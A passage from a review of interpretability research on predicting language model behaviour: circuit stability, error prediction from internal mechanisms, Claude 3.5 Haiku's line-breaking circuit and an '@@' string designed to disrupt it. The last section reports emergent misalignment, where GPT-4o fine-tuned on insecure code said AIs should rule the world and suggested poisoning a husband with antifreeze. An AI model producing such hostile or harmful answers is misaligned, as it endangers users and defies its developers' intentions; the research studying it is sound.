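These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Some connections appeared only in circuits for one range of words, but adding them to the connections that all the circuits shared improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of prompt alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. In interchange interventions on those four models, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied activations from a prompt with words in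 one range into a prompt with words in another, and the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time.

The tests can also detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different parts for the two rules, and the circuits found for the two cues differed in both what they did and their connections.

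Méloux and colleagues had found many valid circuits in networks with a few neurons, and this study finds something similar in real language models. This is fairly good news for prediction, because a researcher who finds one of several interchangeable circuits can still predict the model's behaviour correctly.

The circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, those found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while those found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. A forecaster who had used only common words to find the circuit would therefore have underestimated what the model could do with rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuits for rarer words having more connections. The pattern mostly reversed when they repeated the study with subject-verb agreement.

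Using more or less common words is also a mild change because it leaves the problem the same, unlike adding a second mention of Mary. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuits for different indirect-object templates could replace one another, so it is unclear how much the differences between those circuits matter.

Claims about which heads a circuit contains need care, because a list of heads can seem to explain a behaviour that actually depends on connections the circuit leaves out. Researchers often test a circuit by leaving all the outgoing connections of its heads and neuron layers intact, including connections that the search removed. In the study, this more lenient test raised accuracy for the connections shared by all the circuits by 22 to 85 percentage points.

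### Guaranteeing that a circuit is stable

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to remove the dependence on particular prompts. Their method randomly deletes some of the prompts, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a connection only if the search selects it in nearly every run, and leaves out connections with mixed results as undecided.

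This procedure comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, every connection it has definitely included or excluded would get the same decision if someone added, removed or replaced up to r prompts. The value of r depends on the probability p of deleting each prompt and the share of runs τ that must agree:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

If p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single prompt. Raising r to 5 with the same τ means deleting about 89% of the prompts in each run, which requires a large set of prompts. Anani and colleagues report values of r as high as 59 with large enough sets.

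The guarantee covers only which connections belong to the circuit, not whether the circuit will behave like the model on a new prompt. A circuit could stay exactly the same under every permitted change to the prompts and still never detect a second "Mary".

Anani and colleagues tested circuits from GPT-2 small on a harder version of the indirect-object task, with prompts that differed systematically from those used to find the circuits. The certified circuit got 91% right, compared with 85% for a circuit found by the standard method and 79% for the full model. Each circuit's figure is the best over a range of sizes. Anani and colleagues count the higher accuracy as an improvement, and it is one if the aim is to isolate the parts that help with the task. But the certified circuit must be right and the model wrong on at least 12% of all prompts. For the standard circuit, the minimum is 6%.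 Someone using either circuit to predict GPT-2's answers would overestimate the model's accuracy, as with the circuit that did better than the model when Mary was mentioned again.

A forecaster would need a guarantee that the circuit's behaviour matches the model's. Anani and colleagues cite Hadad and colleagues (2026), who certify that a given circuit stays faithful to its network under small changes to the input. Their method relies on exact verification, which limits it to small models and simple image datasets. It covers slight adjustments to numerical inputs, not extra sentences in a prompt.

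## Predicting when a language model's answer will be wrong

When a prompt mentioned Mary a second time, the attention heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit kept performing the same kinds of functions, but researchers could not work out the model's answer from them. Predicting only whether an answer will be wrong is easier. If a known mechanism produces a model's right answers on familiar prompts, a forecaster can check whether it still operates on a new prompt, and expect a mistake if it doesn't.

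Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. They predicted whether each answer would be correct, not what it would be. They scored their predictions by AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

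### Locating a variable inside the network

The method starts from a high-level causal model, a short algorithm with named variables that researchers propose as a description of what the network computes. In one task, PriceTag, the network has to determine whether an item's price falls within a range, for example whether $7 is between $5 and $9. The proposed algorithm has two variables, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and outputs yes if both are true.

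To use these variables, the researchers have to find where the network stores them. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so they use a method called Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which looks for directions in the network's activity. DAS uses pairs of prompts, called the base and the source. Suppose the base asks whether $3 is between $5 and $9, and the source asks the same about $7. The answer to the base is no, only because the lower-bound check fails. According to the algorithm, replacing the result of that check with the result from the source would change the answer to the base to yes.

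DAS tests this with an interchange intervention that copies only part of the source's activations. For a single direction q, the base's activations h become

h(new) = h(base) + [q · h(source) − q · h(base)] q

where q · h measures how strongly the activations point in direction q. For example, suppose a layer has just two neurons, with activations (3, 1) for the base and (1, 5) for the source, and q is (0.6, 0.8). The strength along q is 2.6 in the base and 4.6 in the source. The intervention therefore adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which gives (4.2, 2.6). The strength along q now matches the source, and everything at right angles to q is unchanged. With several directions, DAS makes the same change along each of them.

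A training procedure adjusts the directions, but not the network's weights, to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which they match. Huang and colleagues trained the directions on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, and tried different layers and positions in the text. For the price task, they located the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price.

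DAS relies on people or some other method to supply the algorithm. It also assumes that a variable lies along straight directions, and Huang and colleagues accept that it may work poorly for concepts that a network represents in a more complicated way.

### Counterfactual simulation

Once Huang and colleagues have located the variables, they can test whether the network is using them on a new prompt. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, requires a set of familiar prompts that the model is known to have answered correctly.

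Suppose the new prompt uses pounds instead of dollars and asks whether £7 is between £5 and £9, and the model answers yes. If it used the algorithm, both checks must have passed. The test for the lower-bound check goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the part of its activations that should hold the result of the lower-bound check.
2. Choose a verified prompt where the answer is no only because this check fails, such as whether $3 is between $5 and $9.
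3. Run the model on the verified prompt with the saved part inserted, and see whether the answer changes to yes.
4. Repeat with other verified prompts and calculate the share of runs that give the expected answer.

The same procedure tests the upper-bound check, using verified prompts where the price is too high.

If the model reached its answer in the usual way, the saved value should have its usual effect when inserted into other prompts. If inserting it changes nothing, the "yes" probably came from something else in the new prompt. Huang and colleagues treat this lack of effect as a sign that the answer is wrong. They use many verified prompts so that the score doesn't depend on the details of any one. In a second version of the method, they score the probabilities of the first few tokens instead, so software doesn't have to recognise a "yes" or "no" in the output.

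To know which answer to expect in step 3, the forecaster needs to know what the variable's value should be. Huang and colleagues allow the forecaster to infer it from either the new prompt or the model's answer to that prompt. A forecaster who doesn't know the right answer has to rely on the model's answer, even if it is wrong. If the network wrongly computed that a price was within the range but stored that result in the normal way, the result would transfer perfectly to the verified prompts, and the method would give the wrong answer a high score.

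Huang and colleagues also propose value probing, in which they train a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the activations that hold it. For a new prompt, the score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. If the activations lie halfway between the patterns for "passed" and "failed", the score is low. Value probing takes less computation than counterfactual simulation because it avoids the extra runs, but it generally predicted less well.

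### Ten changes to familiar prompts

Besides the price task and the indirect-object task, Huang and colleagues tested three tasks where the mechanism is only partly known. In RAVEL, the model names the country a city is in. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In UnlearnHP, the model is told to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter. It is then shown a passage from one of the novels and asked which book it comes from, so an answer that reveals the book counts as wrong.

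They changed the prompts for each task in two ways that should not affect how to solve it, such as adding typos or rewording the question. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, and the ten drops ranged from 1 to 27 percentage points. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

They compared their methods with two common alternatives. The confidence score is based on the probability the model assigns to its own output. An ordinary probe is a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the AUC-ROC for seven of the ten changes. For each change, it uses the best of four versions of the confidence score.

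| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence score | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Country of a city, labels in another language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Country of a city, both examples from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, extra option stating that A is correct | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
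| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. Huang and colleagues report that it improved on existing methods by about 14% on average.

Using the mechanism helped mainly when the prompts changed. On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe did better on three of the five tasks. On the price task, for example, it scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907.

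The city task shows most clearly that counterfactual simulation can still predict errors well when confidence scores become less reliable. Huang and colleagues put two worked examples about cities in the same country in the prompt, then asked about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the best confidence score predicted errors as well as counterfactual simulation did (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the confidence score became much worse at predicting errors (0.739), while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

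The results for MMLU are less clear. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810, which fits Huang and colleagues' statement that causal methods do not outperform confidence scores on this task. But counterfactual simulation was slightly ahead when the questions had a misleading extra option. The known part of the mechanism covers only how the model keeps track of which option it has chosen. A model can do this correctly after choosing the wrong option, so checking this step is little help in predicting whether the choice was right.

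### Whether the mechanism did the predicting

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in several ways, so its better results might not be due to the causal role of the activations it uses. A fairer comparison applies the same type of probe to different activations. When the names were in Chinese, a probe scored 0.806 on the activations that held the causal variable and 0.607 on those at the last token. For the city task with labels in another language, the scores were 0.910 and 0.808. On MMLU and the Harry Potter task, the causal variable is at the last token, and the two probes scored almost the same.

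These comparisons suggest that when prompts change, the activations a model uses to reach its answers predict correctness better than other activations do, though there are exceptions. On reworded indirect-object prompts, a probe on activations outside the causal variable scored 0.749, compared with 0.665 for the probe on the causal variable.

A causal role isn't enough to make a variable a good predictor of errors. Located activations that did better in interchange interventions also predicted correctness better on familiar prompts, up to a point. But some activations in early layers with strong causal effects predicted errors poorly on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right. A forecaster therefore has to find a step that tends to fail when the answer is wrong.

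This is consistent with the finding that attention heads can predict which rule a model will use to form questions, even though ablating those heads has almost no effect. That study compared many models, and a by-product of learning a rule can distinguish models that learned it from those that did not. Huang and colleagues compared different prompts given to one model, so they needed a sign that changes when the model processes a particular prompt incorrectly.

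Their result is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can improve predictions, because they compared their methods with alternatives that did not use that knowledge. But the prediction is limited, because the forecaster has to run the model on the new prompt and then run it again for every verified prompt in the test. With 20 verified prompts, the test takes about 20 times as much computation as producing the answer. The method also can't predict an error on a prompt before someone runs the model on it.

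The method is most accurate on tasks where people need it least, such as the price task and the indirect-object task, where it scored 0.997. Anyone who knows the algorithm for these tasks can calculate the right answer and compare it with the model's. The results for the city task are more useful, because knowing that the model retrieves a country from memory does not reveal which country is right. Huang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders, who usually rely on costly human annotation, could use such methods to decide which examples to check first.

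It is also unclear how well the approach works on larger models. On familiar city prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 for a Llama model with 13 billion weights, compared with 0.649 for the best confidence score. The version based on the first few tokens scored only 0.608, so the higher score depended heavily on recognising the answer in the output. Huang and colleagues did not try counterfactual simulation on a model with 70 billion weights because it required too much computation.

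### Errors in written reasoning

Language models often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody has a short algorithm that describes how a model produces every step, so Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, 2025) looked for general signs of error in the network's internal computation.

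They replaced the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, which is trained to perform roughly the same computation using features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each reasoning step, they traced the strongest influences back from the output, through the active features, to the words of the prompt. The result is an attribution graph, which shows what influenced the output and how strongly.

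Zhao and colleagues kept the parts of each graph that accounted for most of the influence, typically 80%, and summarised them with statistics such as the number of active features, how strongly they were active, which layers they were in and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to tell right steps from wrong ones.

The table compares the classifier's AUC-ROC on three kinds of problem with the best score among ten other methods, including confidence scores and probes. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems.

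| Problems | Attribution graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The classifier transferred badly between kinds of problem, so it must have learned signs of error that are specific to each kind. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on GSM8K, worse than a confidence measure that needed no training. After training on GSM8K, it scored 0.46 on the logic problems, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds together restored most of the performance. To use this classifier on a new kind of problem, a forecaster would therefore first need examples of the model's mistakes on that kind.

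The connections in the graph also contributed less than the individual features. Zhao and colleagues retrained the arithmetic classifier with one group of statistics removed at a time. Its score fell from 0.925 to 0.909 without the statistics on connections, and to 0.883 without those on the strength and influence of individual features. Removing the group that included the probability of the model's output, which anyone can obtain without building a graph, reduced the score to 0.896, still well above the other methods. The internal activity therefore carries useful information, but much of it does not depend on how the parts are connected.

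A high AUC-ROC can also mislead when mistakes are rare. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logic problems were wrong. To catch 95% of those errors, the classifier would also have to flag 79% of the correct steps. Among 100,000 steps, it would catch 190 of the 200 errors but also flag about 79,000 correct steps. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, it would have to flag 37% of the correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and say that it takes too much computation to be a practical checker.

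In one example, Zhao and colleagues used a graph to correct a mistake. The model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7 and went on to get the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These cases show that some features linked to errors also cause them, but two hand-picked examples can't show that this holds for most of what the classifier uses.

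Attribution graphs also differ between right and wrong answers when a model answers questions using documents from a search. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three sets of questions. The graphs for right answers had longer chains of influence and more connections, and depended less on any single hub. Right answers also drew more on the middle layers, while wrong ones relied more on the early layers. Guo and colleagues found similar patterns in a second model and built an error detector from them. They interpret the differences as a sign that the model combines evidence when it is right and matches words superficially when it is wrong. The differences could also come from the questions, since a model tends to get harder questions wrong and these may produce different graphs whatever the answer.

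Other researchers use such graphs to explain mistakes they already know about. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analyses a mathematics problem in which the model's wrong choice depended mostly on the marker at the start of the text and hardly at all on the reasoning in the prompt. In Anderson's terms, this explanation is a reduction. The pattern could be used to predict errors if someone showed that it reliably precedes them on other problems.

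Researchers can also look for errors without knowing what causes them or having access to the network's internals. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) compares the structure of a model's written solutions. Correct solutions tend to share more of their structure than incorrect ones, so a step that differs from those in the other solutions may be wrong.

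### A contest with olympiad problems

Counterfactual simulation and attribution graphs assess answers or steps that a model has already produced. A harder task is to predict from one successful answer how the model will handle related problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets this task in a public contest. AIMO stands for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition in which AI systems solve difficult mathematics problems they have not seen before.

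Each case in the contest consists of a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as different wording, new variable names or an irrelevant fact. Contestants predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions of the problem. The organisers classify the model's solution as robust unless it fails on most of the changed versions.

To produce these versions, mathematicians write a short program that solves each problem step by step. For example, one problem gives the lengths of a triangle's three sides and asks for the length of a segment in a related figure. The organisers can change the three lengths and use the program to compute the new answer. They plan to use 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and at least eight models. That would provide roughly 1,200 cases for developing methods and 240 for the final test.

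In early trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved one problem every time in its original form but only 60% of the time after it was reworded. On another problem, typing errors cut the success rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30%. Štefánik and colleagues chose these as examples of large drops, so they do not show how fragile the models are on average.

The organisers have tested two simple methods on a model with 8 billion weights. A probe of its activations predicted robustness correctly in up to 58% of cases, and a classifier based on signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores had a spread of about 7.5 percentage points for the probe and 10 for the classifier across ten rounds of testing, so the probe may be hardly better than guessing. Neither method uses an explanation of how the model solves the problems.

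Despite the contest's name, a winning entry might not use a mechanism either. The rules allow contestants to use weights, activations, output probabilities and any other statistics about the model's behaviour. They also appear to let a team write its own variants of a problem, run the model on them and count the failures. This could predict robustness very well, but it would be sampling and would not require understanding the model. To find out whether mechanisms help, the organisers would have to compare entries that use them with entries that don't, given the same amount of computation.

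The contest has no final results yet. Its website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, gives 25 October 2026 as the deadline for entries, and Štefánik and colleagues planned to publish the final ranking on 1 December.

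## Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku and an input designed to disrupt it

Contestants in the AIMO challenge must predict which changes to a problem will make a model fail. Someone who understood how a model produces its answer might be able to design such a change. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) designed one for a simple behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work.

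Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. A model predicting such text should output a newline, the token that ends a line, when the next word would run past the limit. People can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, without their lengths or any mark at the edge of the page.

Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on ordinary prose from which they had removed the line breaks and inserted new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

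### The aluminum prompt

The main example is a passage with a limit of 50 characters per line. Its first two lines have 49 and 47 characters. The third so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters and leaves room for 8 more. The next word is "aluminum", which takes up 9 characters with the space before it, so the model should predict a newline, and it does, with 79% probability. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which takes up only 4 characters with the space, and the model stays on the same line.

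Gurnee and colleagues began with an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the features that influenced it. Zhao and colleagues also used attribution graphs, for steps of written reasoning. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line activated features for the distance to the limit. These combined with features for the expected word, "aluminum", to make a newline more likely.

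A graph like this explains a single output. To find out how the model handles other widths and words, the researchers examined the features across many passages and studied the weights of the attention heads involved. They had first tried working without the features but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for.

### Counting the characters

The list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers use this information to estimate the number of characters since the last newline.

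One head in the first layer attends to the last newline for about four tokens, then gradually spreads its attention over the tokens after it. If all its attention is on the newline, the line must still be short, and the head's output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. If none is, about eight tokens have gone by, and the output indicates a count near 40, because tokens average roughly five characters, including spaces. The head adjusts this estimate when the tokens are shorter or longer than usual.

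Other heads do the same over different distances, and the model adds their outputs. The combined output of the five main heads in the first layer predicts the true count with an R² of 0.93, where R² is the share of the variation in the count that the prediction accounts for. With 11 heads from the first two layers, R² is 0.97.

The model stores the character count as a position along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. In those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve. Ten features are each active over one stretch of the curve, and neighbouring stretches overlap. The stretches are longer at higher counts, so the model distinguishes those counts less sharply. Classifiers trained to read the count from activations early in the network typically missed by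 about five characters.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses this curve. Ablating its dimensions seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. The researchers could also change whether the model ended the line in the aluminum prompt by replacing the activations for the count at the end of the prompt with the average activations for other counts.

### Comparing the count with the line width

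At each newline token, the model uses a similar curve to store the length of the line that just ended. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the current count with this length to detect that a line is nearly full.

An attention head scores an earlier position by how well a list of numbers computed there matches one computed at the current position. If the count and the width each lay along a straight line, the score would be proportional to their product. It would simply grow as the line got longer, without peaking near the limit. With curves, the head can rotate one against the other so that they match only when a certain number of characters remain. A simplified version with a single circle shows how:

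score = cos(2π(i + d − k)/T)

Here i is the count, k is the line width, T is the number of characters in one full turn of the circle, and d is a fixed offset. The score is highest when i = k − d. A head with d = 8 would therefore attend most strongly to the newline when 8 characters remain, whatever the width.

The modular addition networks use the same trigonometry, and its weakness in both cases is that a single circle gives a broad peak. If T is 300, a count 20 characters away from the peak still scores 0.91. Averaging this score with those from circles that turn two and three times as fast reduces it to 0.63. Haiku's curve is close to a combination of such circles. A description built from them accounts for at most 10 percentage points less of the variation than the best description with the same number of dimensions.

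The rotation is visible in the heads' weights. Before a boundary head acts on them, the directions for a count and a width have a similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means identical. Multiplying them by the head's weights raises the maximum similarity to nearly 1, and each width then best matches a count slightly below it.

A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space. The first one Gurnee and colleagues describe produces similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. The model combines several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish all the distances that matter. The researchers report that after finding one such head, they correctly predicted that there would have to be others. They also expected from the weights that each head would respond most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and the heads' attention on real text confirmed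 this. These predictions came from knowledge of the mechanism, but they concern the model's internals, not its output.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

Late in the network, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the word it expects next in directions that are nearly at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a boundary from average activations and used it to predict where newlines belonged in real text, with an AUC of 0.91. Some errors arise because Haiku expects the wrong word.

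The most influential feature in the aluminum graph activates when the next word would overrun the line. It raised the probability of a newline and lowered that of "aluminum".

Haiku's probabilities at the end of a line were quite different from those for the same text without line breaks. It seems, then, that we can't forecast the newline's probability simply by taking the model's word probabilities for the text without line breaks and adding up those of every word too long to fit.

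### An input that disrupts the count

To find an input that would disrupt the count, Gurnee and colleagues examined the counting heads on a wider range of text. Some of these heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in certain passages of code they attended to the string `@@` instead. This string appears in diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, it can make sense to start counting at the `@@` rather than at the beginning of the line.

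The researchers then inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, while keeping the line length the same. As they had predicted, the heads attended to the `@@` as well as to the earlier newline, and the model's newline prediction failed. They compare this to visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks.

To test whether any meaningless string would have this effect, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately, but the newline usually remained the most likely token. Whether the two characters were the same made no clear difference. Only a few strings disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of those look like code or separators, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. The effect on the newline's probability correlated with how strongly the counting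 heads attended to the string.

This control makes it more credible that `@@` disrupts line breaking by affecting the counting heads, but the evidence is still a correlation across strings. A more direct test would be to insert `@@`, restore the heads' original attention and see whether the newline prediction returns.

The researchers also asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter, and inserting `@@` into one of them disrupted this judgement too. When the part after the `@@` was longer than the other text, the model chose the other text as the shorter one, so it was not simply favouring the text that contained `@@`. This is what one would expect if the count restarts at the `@@`.

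### What did the predicting

Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted how an unchanged model would respond to a new kind of input. Wang and colleagues had done something similar with GPT-2, but they worked out their prompts from a description of the circuit's algorithm. The description of Haiku's counting mechanism doesn't mention `@@`. Gurnee and colleagues knew from the mechanism which heads to watch, and they discovered the effect of `@@` on those heads by watching them process code.

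In Anderson's terms, this is partly reconstruction. The researchers had observed how some components respond to `@@` in code, and from this they inferred an unobserved output in prose. A fuller reconstruction would start from the weights. At least for heads in the first layer, someone could in principle calculate how strongly a newline attends to every token in the vocabulary. They could then list the tokens that compete with the previous newline, which might include strings nobody would think to try.

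The prediction was also qualitative. It specified that the model would get worse at predicting the newline, but not by how much. Even the direction of the effect is hard to derive from the observation alone. If the count restarted partway through the current line, there would seem to be more room for "aluminum", but if it restarted partway through a finished line, the limit would seem narrower, which should favour a newline.

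Someone who knew nothing about the circuit could have found disruptive strings by trial and error. Gurnee and colleagues list seven among the 180, so about one attempt in 25 would have succeeded, and running the model on a short prompt 25 times takes very little computation. Measuring how much a string distracts the heads also requires running at least the early layers on the altered prompt, so it saves little computation over checking the output.

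The circuit is more useful for predicting how far the effect should extend. Knowing that `@@` interferes with the count gives us a reason to expect errors wherever the model relies on that count, including when it compares the lengths of two texts, whereas finding `@@` by trial and error would show only that it disrupts one prediction in one passage.

### What the account leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into a single line width. It might use the longest line so far, or an average weighted towards recent lines.

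The difference could affect the output if the passage asked for element 29, copper. The word and its space would bring the third line to 49 characters. Copper would fit if the model uses the longest earlier line, which has 49 characters, but not if it uses an average of 49 and 47. The aluminum and tin versions can't show which rule the model uses, because both rules lead to the same prediction for each. Since the model's count is also imprecise, a forecaster could at best give a probability for copper.

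The researchers also note that they did not study how the model allows for uncertainty in its count, how it adapts when the line width changes partway through a document, or what it does when several words of different lengths could come next. Words of more than one token also seem to involve something beyond the flat boundary. Special cases such as web links and footnotes, where the visible text is shorter than the code behind it, remain unexplored. A forecaster would need to know about these cases because a model that handles ordinary prose well is most likely to go wrong on them.

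### Longer lines and other models

The curve in Haiku describes counts up to 150. Evidence about longer lines comes from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, which researchers could study because its weights are public. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in Llama that looks like a helix. As the count rises, the curve circles in two dimensions and climbs steadily in a third.

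Todd and colleagues compared the activations with an ideal helix. The R² was 0.69 for character counts from 20 to 150, but fell to 0.18 when they extended the range to 300. The ideal helix completes a turn every 155 characters, but the activations did not make a second turn in the three dimensions measured.

Extrapolating the helix from short lines would therefore have given the wrong prediction for long ones. Llama may still represent counts above 150 in other directions, since the researchers chose the three dimensions using text with 150-character lines. Its line breaks did become less accurate at larger widths. Someone could have guessed this from the widening features in Haiku, but also from common sense alone.

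The length of the turn may come from the choice of text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a replication on models with public weights, fitted turns of 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B and 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B. All three are close to the 150-character lines T-Tech used, and it would be surprising if models from three different companies had all learned this length. If the length of the turn reflects the range of counts in the sample, there was little reason to expect a second turn after 150. Repeating the fit on text with a different line width would test this.

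A good fit did not show that Llama depends on the helix, either. Ablating the three helix dimensions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, where the fit was good. Ablating the three directions in which the average activations vary most did much more harm. At a width of 150, it raised the average error in placing line breaks from 7.6 to 22.5 characters.

The helix still helped improve the model. Todd and colleagues trained Llama to bring its activations closer to the ideal shape, without training it on the correct line breaks. Its average error across widths of up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying only the helix part of the improved activations into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere in the network. A description can therefore help researchers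 change a behaviour even if it doesn't account for most of what produces it.

T-Tech also measured how accurately various models place line breaks in text with 150-character lines, and how well a linear formula predicts the character count from their activations. For GPT-2 and Gemma 3, the accuracy figures cover several model sizes, but the R² for the linear formula is for only one.

| Model | Correct newline predictions | Best R² for reading the count |
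|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 | 64–75% | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 |

How readable the count is in a model is a poor guide to how well the model places newlines. The count is about equally readable in the two Pythia models, but the larger one places far more newlines correctly. It is much less readable in Gemma 3 than in the smaller Pythia model, yet Gemma 3 is far more accurate. This makes sense if counting is only one step, since a model also has to estimate the line width, anticipate the next word and compare them. A linear formula may also miss a count that a model stores on a strongly curved path.

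The count was most readable between layers 3 and 18, depending on the model, whereas Haiku's count is already accurate in the first two layers. A researcher who knew Haiku's mechanism would have a good idea of what to look for in another model, but would have to search the layers to find it.

### How often attribution graphs give an explanation

Line breaking is an unusually favourable case. In 2025, Anthropic researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the varied prompts they tried. The examples they published in detail were successes. The estimate rests on their own judgement of whether they had learned something, and they could learn something from a graph without being able to predict the model's behaviour on a new prompt.

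Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model does consistently well and that are common in its training data, because the mechanisms are likely to be clearer. This is sensible advice for finding circuits, but it favours behaviours that are already easy to predict without studying the circuits. Haiku usually ends lines correctly, so a forecaster could predict its line breaks by counting characters. The failures people most want to predict tend to occur on tasks that are unfamiliar to the model or that it performs unreliably, and by the same reasoning, clear mechanisms are harder to find for those tasks.

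## Predicting changes of character after fine-tuning

Gurnee and colleagues could say exactly where a line should break. Honesty, hostility and flattery are harder to define, because these traits appear in many situations, in answers that may have nothing else in common. Companies shape them by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a much smaller set of examples than the huge collection of text it first learned from. These companies would like to predict how fine-tuning will change a model's character.

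### Insecure code and hostile answers

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it hostile on subjects unrelated to programming, a result that surprised even specialists. They had fine-tuned the model, which was then behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards, the model told the researchers that AIs should rule the world. When they posed as a user who had had enough of their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

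Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with human values or its developers' intentions. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, showed no misalignment after the same training unless the researchers asked it for code.

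Two control experiments make the result harder to explain. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that Betley and colleagues trained one model on the same requests with secure code, and another on the same insecure code but with users asking for it for educational purposes. Neither became misaligned. A forecaster who looked only at the code would have expected the second model to turn out like the misaligned one.

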